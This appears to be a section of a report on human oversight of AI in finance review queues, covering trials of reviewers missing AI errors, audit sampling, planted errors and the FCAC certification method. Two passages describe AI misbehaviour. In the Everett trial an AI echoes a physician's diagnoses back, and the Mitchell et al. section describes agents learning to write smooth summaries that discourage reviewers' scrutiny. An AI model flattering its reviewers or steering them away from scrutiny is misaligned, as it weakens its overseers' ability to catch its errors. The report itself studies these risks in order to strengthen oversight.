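AI errors can still mislead trained people. *When you work with intelligent machines*, a physician's overview (Bihorac, 2026), describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI's answers. Those who could consult accurate suggestions throughout scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions contained errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

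Explaining a model's predictions may not help reviewers much. In another experiment that Bihorac describes, Jabbour and colleagues found that the accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used restored little of the lost accuracy. An evidence packet that highlights where the software found an invoice total is more likely to help, because the reviewer can read the total herself, whereas a highlighted area of lung still needs interpretation.

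People can also accept a suggestion they distrust. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small pilot in which the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Asking reviewers how much they trust the software is therefore a poor way to estimate the share of errors they catch.

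In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported what happened when an AI system deteriorated as people used it. They asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians were told that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

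The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. In the last block, the sound did not match the picture on the screen, which should have been a further warning.

The 58% in the last block is also a catch rate, because there were only two possible answers and the system always gave the wrong one. The table lists it with the other catch rates.

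| Source | Reviewers | Right despite a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Very experienced radiologists | 46% |
| Wiles and colleagues | Managers told that an AI tool made the document | About 44% |
| Wiles and colleagues | Managers told that an "AI employee" made it | About 37% |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Physicians and final-year students | 58% |

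The two rows for managers cover only those whose organisations list AI agents on a chart. These figures are all well below the 80% in the invented operation. Comparing an invoice total with a purchase order is easier than judging a heart murmur, and invoice reviewers often know from the failed check where to look, so 80% may be realistic for a mismatch in quantity. A firm should assume a lower figure for judgements such as whether a pattern of transfers is suspicious, until it has measured its own.

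Conditions in a real queue could also be worse than in these experiments. Schlicker and colleagues let the physicians replay each recording as often as they liked, whereas an invoice reviewer has a backlog and an average of six minutes per item. The experiments involved tens of cases, while a reviewer in the invented operation decides 750 items a month.

Errors are also rarer in a queue. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of the later cases, while 9% of the items in the invented queue had one. People tend to miss what they are searching for, such as a weapon in luggage, more often when it is rare. A reviewer who has approved 40 correct invoices in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

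Analysts who review money-laundering alerts may instead get into the habit of dismissing them. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) quotes industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false alarms. At that rate, an analyst who dismissed every alert would be right more than 19 times out of 20, but would also dismiss the genuine ones.

### Does it help to form a view first?

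Making reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's did not improve accuracy overall in a study of physicians. Schlicker and colleagues assigned half the physicians to judge each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer and then revise their own if they wished. In the last block, these physicians were right 52% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 65% for those who saw it from the start.

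The accuracy of the physicians' first answers, given without the AI's help, stayed steady across all four blocks. From the second block onwards, it was higher than their accuracy with the AI's help. But their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that this led the physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

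Other trials have had better results. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found that, among 240 trainee teachers, those who judged classroom scenarios before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to follow it when it was misleading. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it first.

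In a trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bihorac also describes, 70 US physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that was not significant. The order did affect the AI's answers. When the AI had seen the physician's list of three diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges analysed, compared with 3% when it answered first. An agent that reads the reviewer's opinion and then agrees with it adds very little, so a queue that asks reviewers for a first view should keep that view from the agent until the agent has made its proposal.

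The trials differ in too many ways to say exactly when judging first works. It may help people who have grounds to stand by their answer. A reviewer who has typed $280 from a payment instruction can check the instruction again when the software proposes a different amount, as the second employee at Citigroup could have done, but a physician who thought she heard a murmur can only replay the same recording.

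In the heart-sound trial, physicians settled disagreements with the software on their own, usually when their confidence was already falling. A queue could instead lock the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement to a second reviewer, who would see both answers without knowing which came from the software. Nobody seems to have tested this in finance.

If recording a first view added one minute to each of the 1,500 reviews in the invented operation, it would take 25 hours and cost $1,250 a month. At $400 an error, it would pay for itself by catching about three more errors a month, which would raise the catch rate from 80% to a little over 82%. Given Schlicker's result, the catch rate could also fall, so the firm should try it on half the items and compare the two halves.

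### When review makes results worse

In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who used it were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. According to Medical Economics, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues use evidence of this kind to argue in the medical journal JAMA that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

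The wrong-change rate shows when this happens. Reviewers remove p·d errors per item and introduce (1 − p)·f, where p is the share of proposals that are wrong, d the catch rate and f the wrong-change rate. They introduce more errors than they remove when

p < f / (d + f)

With a catch rate of 80% and a wrong-change rate of 1%, that point is 1.2%. In the invented queue, 9.3% of proposals are wrong, so review corrects far more errors than it introduces. Among the 8,500 invoices that skip the queue, only 0.7% are wrong. If the same reviewers checked these too, they would catch 48 errors but introduce errors into 84 correct invoices, and total errors would rise from 102 to 138.

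Emanuel's argument is strong against reviewing everything but much weaker against reviewing well-chosen exceptions, because the software's advantage is smallest on the items it marks as uncertain. The count also gives all errors equal weight, although a wrong change that delays a payment by a day is acceptable if review also stops a fraud.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates the same tradeoff for security alerts with a simulation. When analysts reviewed few alerts, the system acted on 97.1% of real attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed every alert, those shares fell to 88.5% and 0.7%. Fewer real attacks were caught because the simulated analysts mistakenly dismiss 10% of those they see. The figures are assumptions, not measurements, but a bank whose analysts review every fraud alert faces the same tradeoff.

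Reviewers' overrides can be wrong more often than right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their own. When the two disagreed, the final diagnosis was right 96% of the time if the clinician accepted the AI's answer and 32% of the time if the clinician rejected it. Across 1,300 assessments, the clinicians corrected 384 of their own errors after seeing the AI's answer and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses.

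Like half of those in the heart-sound trial, these clinicians had made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. They gained a great deal from the advice because this AI was usually right. Whether reviewers are wrong to defer depends on how good the advice is, which they often can't tell from a single item.

Gies Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate discounted good advice because it relied on AI. If a manager responds to a missed fraud by telling reviewers to be more sceptical, the reviewers may catch more errors but also make more wrong changes. The manager will see only the catches unless somebody counts both.

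### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

The trials so far measure what happens within a session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim that over months and years "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new data.

One argument is that an agent produces plans, database queries, tool results and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for approval. People develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also stop doing the underlying work, so they lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the operator gets less practice as the machine improves but then has to take over in the hardest cases.

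Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, an agent trained on their approvals learns to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. In the invented operation, reviewers approve about 1,374 proposals a month, of which 28, or 2%, are wrong. If they caught half of the wrong proposals, nearly 5% of the approvals would be wrong. A vendor that retrained its software on these decisions would teach it that those errors were correct, and the next version would make them with more confidence.

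They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent acts and asks for authorisation. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong and can themselves discourage independent thought. The third is that well-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this assumes future reliability, which training on the approval of inattentive people would not produce.

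Some evidence fits their account. Choi and Xie found that junior accountants accepted suggestions the software had flagged as doubtful, as one would expect of people who never learned the work without it. But they may have done so simply because juniors know less, whatever software they use.

Other evidence fits less well with a general decline. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites tests of several agent systems in which results were better when a person could step in than when the agent worked alone. Those tests show that oversight can work at a given moment, but they are too short to show whether it lasts. In the heart-sound trial, the physicians' unassisted accuracy did not fall, although forty recordings are too few to count as extended use. Their confidence did fall, which may have made them more willing to defer to the AI, but the trial does not establish this.

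The most direct test of learning that Bihorac describes involved fourth-year medical students in China. The students attempted a difficult case a week after researchers withdrew the AI tools. Of those who had used a tool that only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% solved it, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The result rests on a single case, and the analysis left out about a fifth of the students, but it suggests that using AI does not always weaken skill and that the design of the tool matters.

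On balance, Mitchell and colleagues are right that a firm can't assume its reviewers will stay as good as they were when it introduced the software. But it's unproven that their skill must decline, and nobody has published a study that follows finance reviewers for long enough to find out. Such a study would give the same people comparable items every few months, some with a proposal and some without.

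Many of the remedies they propose are worth adopting before the question is settled, including regular practice without the software, breaks, rotation between tasks, and removing output targets that reward fast approval. They also suggest planting known errors to see who catches them, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people will learn to satisfy the measure. They also propose having people commit to a view before seeing the agent's, but this remedy failed in the heart-sound trial three months later.

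### Where the saved time goes

Software clearly saves time on routine steps. The accountants Choi and Xie studied spent less of their week on data entry and more on talking to clients and checking quality, and the bank BNY reports large savings on each payment validation. It is less clear how much the people who work on exceptions benefit, because the easy items leave the queue first.

Suppose the 1,500 exceptions in the invented operation consist of 1,000 easy ones that take three minutes each and 500 hard ones that take 12. The average is six minutes and the total is 150 hours. Better software then completes 600 of the easy ones.

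| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy exceptions | 1,000 | 400 |
| Hard exceptions | 500 | 500 |
| Total hours | 150 | 120 |
| Average review | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

The queue is 40% shorter, but the work has fallen by only 20%. With the easy items gone, the average review takes a third longer, even though reviewers haven't slowed down. A manager who cut the team in proportion to the queue would leave it short of time, and one who kept a six-minute target would push reviewers to rush the hard cases, where careful work matters most. The day also becomes more tiring without the easy items to provide some relief.

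Better alerts can also increase the work, because genuine alerts usually need more investigation than false ones. According to the money-mule study, the analysts' burden did not grow in proportion to the rise from 211 to 302 alerts, because more of the alerts were genuine. But if closing a false alarm takes 20 minutes and working through a genuine case takes an hour, the three analysts' total workload rose from about 156 hours a month to about 280, an increase of 79%. The bank may well think catching more mules is worth the extra hours, but it should budget for them.

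Some of the review time shifts to other people. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the managers who caught fewer errors under the "AI employee" label also asked for more additional review. A team could report faster first reviews while its senior staff spend more time on escalated items.

Few studies in finance have measured whether an agent's help makes reviews of comparable items longer or shorter. Even Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume a review time for their simulation. A firm can measure the effect from its own decision records by comparing review times within each type of exception, along with error rates and the number of second reviews and escalations. Cutting a review from six minutes to two is a saving only if the catch rate holds. Saving four minutes on each of 1,500 reviews a month is worth $5,000, but if each missed error costs $400, a fall in the catch rate from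 80% to 71% would cancel that out.

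## Checking the queue and changing how much is automated

A firm can calculate its override rate and review times from its decision records, but not its error rate. In the invented operation, the records show that reviewers changed about 126 of the month's 1,500 proposals. They do not show which of those changes were wrong, which 28 errors reviewers approved, or which 60 invoices were processed incorrectly without anyone opening them. Some of these errors will surface when a supplier complains, but an overpaid supplier has little reason to complain.

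### Selective labels

Data have *selective labels* when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Once a bank has blocked a card payment, for example, nobody finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Similar payments that went through are an unreliable substitute. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the person who made the decisions may have known things that the records leave out. An analyst may have released a transfer because she recognised the customer's voice, but had no such reason to trust the blocked transfers that look the same in the records.

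One solution is to let a few suspicious payments through at random. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat uses made-up figures to show how the payments company Stripe did this. Out of a million payments, 100,000 have a risk score above 50, and the software would normally block them all. The company instead lets 5% of them through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 prove fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 high-scoring payments, so that group contains about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through, so the rule catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

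To learn this, the company has to let some real fraud through. Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget for the losses and releasing more payments with scores near 50, where the software is least sure, than payments with scores near 100. The company then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. A bank cannot do this with possible sanctions matches, and it should not do it with customers' money unless it covers their losses.

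An invoice team can investigate a blocked invoice without paying it, so the errors it misses are mainly in invoices that the software completes alone. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats cases without a confirmed fraud as unlabelled, not as clean, including cases where an audit may have missed the fraud. Missed errors also lower any error rate that a firm measures. If auditors find 80% of the errors in the invoices they check, a true error rate of 0.7% will be measured as 0.56%.

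### Three checks and their cost

A firm can measure the hidden errors with random audits, planted errors and blind second review. The table shows a monthly plan for the invented operation. It allows 15 minutes for each audit, because the auditor has to repeat every step from the source documents, and six minutes for each of the other checks.

| Check | What it measures | Items | Time and cost | What it misses |
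|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Error rate of invoices that the software completes alone | 267 | 67 hours, $3,340 | Errors that the auditor overlooks too |
| Planted errors | Reviewers' catch rate | 25 | 2.5 hours, $125, plus preparation | Real errors unlike the planted ones |
| Blind second review | Missed errors and wrong changes in the queue | 150 | 15 hours, $750, plus settling disagreements | Mistakes that both reviewers make |

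The plan takes about 85 of the 102 hours the two reviewers have left after their normal work. They would have to do the checks in quiet periods and stop when exceptions arrive, because the queue would otherwise slow down sharply.

### Random audits and sample sizes

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. A firm that finds none can rule out, at 95% confidence, every rate for which that chance is below 5%. To support a limit of p, it therefore needs

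n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, this gives 299 audits. Lonkar also gives a shortcut, the *rule of three*, in which the upper limit after n clean audits is about 3/n.

A firm should not plan on a clean result, however. At the invented operation's true rate of 0.7%, a sample of 300 has only a 12% chance of containing no errors, and a single error would push the upper limit above 1%. To have an 80% chance of proving that the rate is below a limit m when it is really r, the firm needs about

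n = [1.645·√(m(1 − m)) + 0.84·√(r(1 − r))]² / (m − r)²

| Limit to prove, if the true rate is 0.7% | Audits | Most errors allowed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 6,000 | 47 | 1,500 hours | $75,000 |
| 1.7% | About 800 | 7 | 200 hours | $10,000 |
| 2% | About 530 | 5 | 133 hours | $6,600 |

The number of audits needed grows so fast because it depends on the square of the gap between the limit and the true rate. Proving a rate below 1% would cost almost as much as a month of errors with no review. The operation needs to test only a limit of 1.7%, because under the cost rule, reviewing an invoice with $400 at stake is worthwhile only above that error rate. At 267 audits a month, it will complete the required 800 in three months.

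These sizes assume that errors are independent and that auditors find all of them. If auditors find only 80% of errors, a result that seems to support a limit of 1% supports a limit of 1.25%. The average error rate can also be low even when one category, such as credit notes from new suppliers, has a high error rate. The firm can audit a larger share of that category, as long as every invoice has some chance of selection and the firm weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

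Audits should combine ordinary review with review of the cases that the software flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks on US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by combining the two kinds of review. The combination still did better when the AI flagged all the errors it could detect (27 jurisdictions to 21), because ordinary review can find errors in cases that the AI passes.

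### Planted errors

A planted error is a test item with a known fault that a manager puts among the real exceptions. The share of planted errors that reviewers stop directly measures their catch rate. After four months, the operation would have results for 100 planted errors. If reviewers stopped 80 of them, the 95% range for the catch rate would be about 71% to 87%. Each of the two reviewers would have seen only about 50, which is too few to rank one against the other.

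The result depends on which errors the manager plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos detected 29% of planted errors when the rating was wrong by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A manager who plants only invoices for ten times the usual amount will therefore overestimate the catch rate.

Missing information may be the hardest fault to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may do better, but a test that plants errors in invoices should still include omissions, such as a missing credit note. Litvak does not know whether the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A finance team can reduce this problem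 by planting copies of faults it has already found through audits and supplier complaints.

A planted invoice must look real to the reviewer but never lead to a payment. Stripe gives its customers test card numbers that work in a sandbox, an environment with no connection to live payments. A queue cannot isolate the whole test this way, because the reviewer would notice, but it can isolate everything after her decision:

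- The manager lists each planted item in a register that reviewers cannot open, and the software never creates a payment instruction for a listed item.
- The payment program separately checks every payment against the register and refuses any match. If it cannot reach the register, it pays nothing.
- The software reveals the test as soon as the reviewer decides, escalates or starts to phone the supplier, so that no supplier gets a puzzling call and no investigator opens a case.
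- Someone outside the payment team compares the register with the bank statement every day.
- Planted items stay out of the accounts, the queue's ordinary statistics and any training data.

Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, though not when. Otherwise the first one they discover will look like a trap.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides the same item without seeing the first decision. The second reviewer should not see the machine's proposal either, since it could mislead both reviewers in the same way. Unlike planted errors, this check uses real exceptions, and it can reveal cases where the first reviewer overrode a correct proposal.

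The comparison can also be used to estimate how many errors both people missed. Suppose that after nine months, the two reviewers have caught the same 80 errors, and each has caught another 20 that the other missed. If their misses are independent, the number that both missed is about 20 × 20 / 80 = 5. That makes about 125 errors in all, of which each reviewer caught 80%. The estimate will be too low if they share a blind spot, as Citibank's three approvers did.

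A third person has to settle the disagreements. Lonkar separates four causes of disagreement: a reviewer made a mistake, the evidence is ambiguous, the instructions are unclear, or the document contradicts itself. Only mistakes belong in a reviewer's error rate. If two people keep choosing different ledger accounts for software subscriptions, the firm probably needs a clearer rule. Lonkar would also keep both original answers after the dispute is settled, so the firm can see which kinds of item its reviewers disagree about.

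### Freshness-constrained audit capacity

The firm has to decide what the software may do next week, but its audits cover only the past three months. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a procedure called *freshness-constrained audit capacity* (FCAC) for making that decision. It is for fraud software that approves low-scoring payments, blocks high-scoring ones and sends the rest to analysts.

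1. The firm sets *action limits*. In most of Deng's tests, at most 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent and at most 5% of automatically blocked ones may be legitimate. The firm also fixes a list of candidate thresholds, up to 40 for each action.
2. It audits payments at random. Every payment has the same known chance of selection, such as 10%, whatever its score.
3. It uses only audits whose answers have arrived. Labels come late in fraud work, because a cardholder may take weeks to dispute a payment.
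4. For each candidate threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the past error rate. With n audits and a share q of errors, the bound is the largest p for which n·[q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] = ln(1/δ). Here δ is the permitted chance of a wrong certificate, divided among all the thresholds, actions and dates in the test.
5. It adds an allowance for change, which is the fastest rise in risk that the firm considers plausible per day, multiplied by the average age of the audits in days.
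6. It issues a *certificate* for a threshold if the bound plus the allowance is within the action limit. The software then uses the certified threshold that automates the most payments.
7. It sends everything else to people. If the evidence is too weak to certify any threshold for approval, automatic approval stops, and the same applies to blocking. If the certified ranges for approving and blocking overlap, only automatic approval continues.

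Deng gives an example from a set of online payments. For one candidate threshold, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days had found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906% and the allowance for change was zero, so the threshold met the 2% limit. The software approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. The fraud rate among the approved payments was 1.48%, which the firm could not have known that day.

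The threshold passed narrowly. If the firm had allowed for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, the allowance would have been about 0.15 points, bringing the total to 2.06%, and the threshold would have failed. A stricter threshold might still have passed.

### Why past audits need an assumption about change

Deng proves that no amount of past data can certify present risk without some assumption about how fast risk changes. Deng compares two possible worlds in which all the scores, audits and answers received so far are identical. The payments that the software is approving today are all legitimate in one world and all fraudulent in the other. Today's answers have not arrived, so the firm sees the same data and makes the same decision in both. Any guarantee that the error rate is below a limit short of 100% would therefore be false in the world where the payments are fraudulent.

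A fraud gang might find a way past the software on Monday, and last month's audits would not reveal it. Stable scores would not rule this out, since the gang may have succeeded by making its payments look ordinary.

The firm must therefore choose the allowance before it sees the audit errors, and it may have little to base the choice on. When Deng tried to derive an allowance from earlier data, the audits were so sparse that the typical upper bound on the change between periods was 8 to 16 times the action limit. If the allowance is too low, the procedure can certify automation that is too risky. In a simulated stress test with risk just above the limit, it wrongly issued a certificate up to 4% of the time with the correct allowance and up to 61% of the time with half that allowance. Setting the allowance 50% too high almost eliminated wrong certificates, but safe automation then passed only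 1.2% of the time, compared with 29.5%.

An allowance for change also raises the number of audits the firm needs. With a limit of 1% and no allowance, about 300 clean audits are enough. If the firm reserves half of that limit for change, it needs about 600. If the allowance uses up the whole limit, no number of old audits is enough.

### What the tests found

Deng tested FCAC on three public datasets, with audit rates of 10%, 20% and 30% respectively and a delay of three periods before each answer arrived. A period is a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments and a longer step for Bitcoin. The last column shows how much automation remained when the firm allowed risk to rise by 2.5% of the approval limit every period.

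| Data | Approval limit | Automated | Reviewed by people | Fraud among approved | Automated with the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% | 5.4% |
| Card payments | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% | 5.4% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% | 59.5% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated payments. The high automation rates are all based on the assumption that risk does not change. For online payments, allowing the fraud rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day ended nearly all automation.

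Deng simulated the audits by revealing, after a delay, a random selection of the answers already in the datasets. No analysts took part, so the tests cannot show how often real auditors would be wrong or whether a bank would save money. A simpler method that set its thresholds once, from earlier audits, needed less review than FCAC on two of the three datasets, though it would not have reacted to new evidence.

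Raising the audit rate at first reduced the total work and then increased it. For online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of items at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. The firm needs enough audits to justify automation, but too many use up the time that automation saves.

A certificate covers the number of errors, not their value. In the card data, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the payments approved. A finance department that adapts the method should therefore set separate limits for large payments.

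### Reading the warning signs

Audits take months to accumulate, so managers also watch daily figures. The override rate is the most popular of these and the easiest to misread, because it can fall by almost the same amount for opposite reasons, as the table shows.

| | Before | Better software | Less careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals in the queue | 140 | 70 | 140 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
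| Override rate | 8.4% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Errors that reviewers approve | 28 | 14 | 84 |

Planted errors would distinguish the two, because reviewers would still stop 80% of them in one case and only 40% in the other. Smaller changes in the override rate may be due to chance, which can easily move it by 1.4 points in either direction when there are 1,500 reviews a month.

A high override rate is also ambiguous. Under the 2011 model guidance of the FDIC (2024) and other US bank supervisors, which they replaced in April 2026, a high rate or overrides that consistently improved results were often a sign that the model needed revision. But reviewers may also be changing correct proposals. The Basel framework, a set of international standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), therefore requires banks to track how credit ratings perform after staff override them.

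Refused applications have no later performance to track, which brings back the problem of selective labels. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from a credit-scoring company, suggests approving a small share of overridden cases to see how they perform. It also advises lenders to find out why an underwriter overrides often, since she may misunderstand the score or know something it leaves out.

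Other signs are more informative together than alone:

| Signs | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall and reviews of similar items get much shorter | Reviewers are approving without reading | Planted errors |
| Overrides fall but review times and the catch rate hold | The software has improved | Random audits, to confirm it |
| Very short reviews and a growing number of old items | Reviewers are rushing easy items and avoiding hard ones | Staffing, and how the queue assigns work |
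| Repeated edits of one field for one supplier | The supplier has a new invoice layout | Earlier invoices that skipped review |
| Repeated edits of one field by one reviewer | She has found a fault that others miss, or misunderstands a rule | Blind second review of those edits |

Repeated edits deserve a quick response because the same fault has probably affected items that nobody reviewed. If reviewers keep correcting the due date on one supplier's invoices, the software is probably also misreading the date on the invoices it completes without review.

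### Widening, narrowing and suspending automation

A firm should extend automation to one kind of item at a time, based on evidence about that kind. Suppose the invented operation sends 200 telephone bills a month to review and wants the software to complete them. With $400 at stake on each bill, the limit on the error rate is 1.7%, and about 175 full checks without an error would support the claim that the software is within it. The 800 audits of other invoices do not count toward the 175, because the software may handle telephone bills differently. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends considering further analysis and a review of controls before a bank extends a model beyond its original use.

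Lonkar proposes releasing the software gradually. It starts in *shadow mode*, recording what it would have done while people still make every decision. The firm then lets it complete a small share of low-risk items before giving it the rest. If reviewers could see the software's proposals, their agreement with it is not enough for it to pass shadow mode, so the firm should compare the software's output with full checks.

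A firm should widen automation only when it can show that the error rate is below the limit. It should narrow automation as soon as it can no longer show this, without waiting for proof that the rate is too high. A new model, prompt, rule or threshold is also a reason to narrow automation, because the earlier audits tested a different system. Lonkar would requalify the whole system after any such change. A shift in the kinds of documents arriving is a weaker reason to narrow automation, and should lead first to extra audits.

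A few events justify suspending automation at once:

- a payment to a new bank account that nobody verified;
- a check that has stopped running;
- a payment with no decision record;
- six or more errors in a month's 267 audits.

At the normal error rate of 0.7%, the audits would reach six errors by chance in about 1% of months. If the rate tripled, they would reach six in only about half of all months. A firm that wants faster warning has to audit more or accept more false alarms. Any reviewer should be able to suspend automation. Before it restarts, the cause should be known, new audits should be done, and the person responsible for the system should approve. Somebody should also recheck the items completed since the fault began.

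The firm also needs a plan for the work that returns to people when it automates less. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices would take 1,000 hours a month, about four times the hours the operation has. In Deng's card data, people reviewed 46% of payments on average, but in at least 5% of the periods they had to review every one. The invoice team could return to the last software version that passed its tests and treat the remaining work like any other queue overflow.

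### Learning from reviewers' edits

Reviewers' decisions are a plentiful and free source of training data, but some are wrong. In the invented operation, the error rate is about 11% for reviewers' changes and 2% for their approvals. A second person already has to sign off on each change, which can keep errors out of the training data. If that person catches 80% of the wrong changes, only about 2% of the remaining ones will be wrong. Approvals get no such check, so the firm should train only on those that an audit or blind second review has confirmed, or give the others less weight.

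Whether an edit is useful for training also depends on the reason for it. If a reviewer corrects a total that the software misread, training on the correction helps the software read totals. But if she raises a payment because the warehouse forgot to record ten boxes, as in the printer-paper example, training on that edit would teach the software to pay for goods that nobody has recorded. The firm can use the reason codes in the decision record to separate these cases.

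A model trained only on the items it sent to people will also learn little about the rest. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest fraud scores. In its simulations, a model using such data could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud however many claims it was trained on. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their scores, appeared to solve the problem because claims with low scores were sometimes investigated too. Manapat describes a model at Stripe that performed much worse than the previous year's because the earlier model had blocked most of the fraud the new one needed to learn from. Random audits supply the missing examples, provided that each audited item is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection.

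The final test of a retrained model should use audited answers that played no part in its training. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated company, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who stole orders. It treated the company's past decisions as the correct answers, as its instructions recommended. The company's fraud software had warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, 199 of whom were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it left active were thieves too. The agent's model scored a high AUROC of 0.932 against these past decisions, which measured how well it had learned to repeat them, mistakes included.
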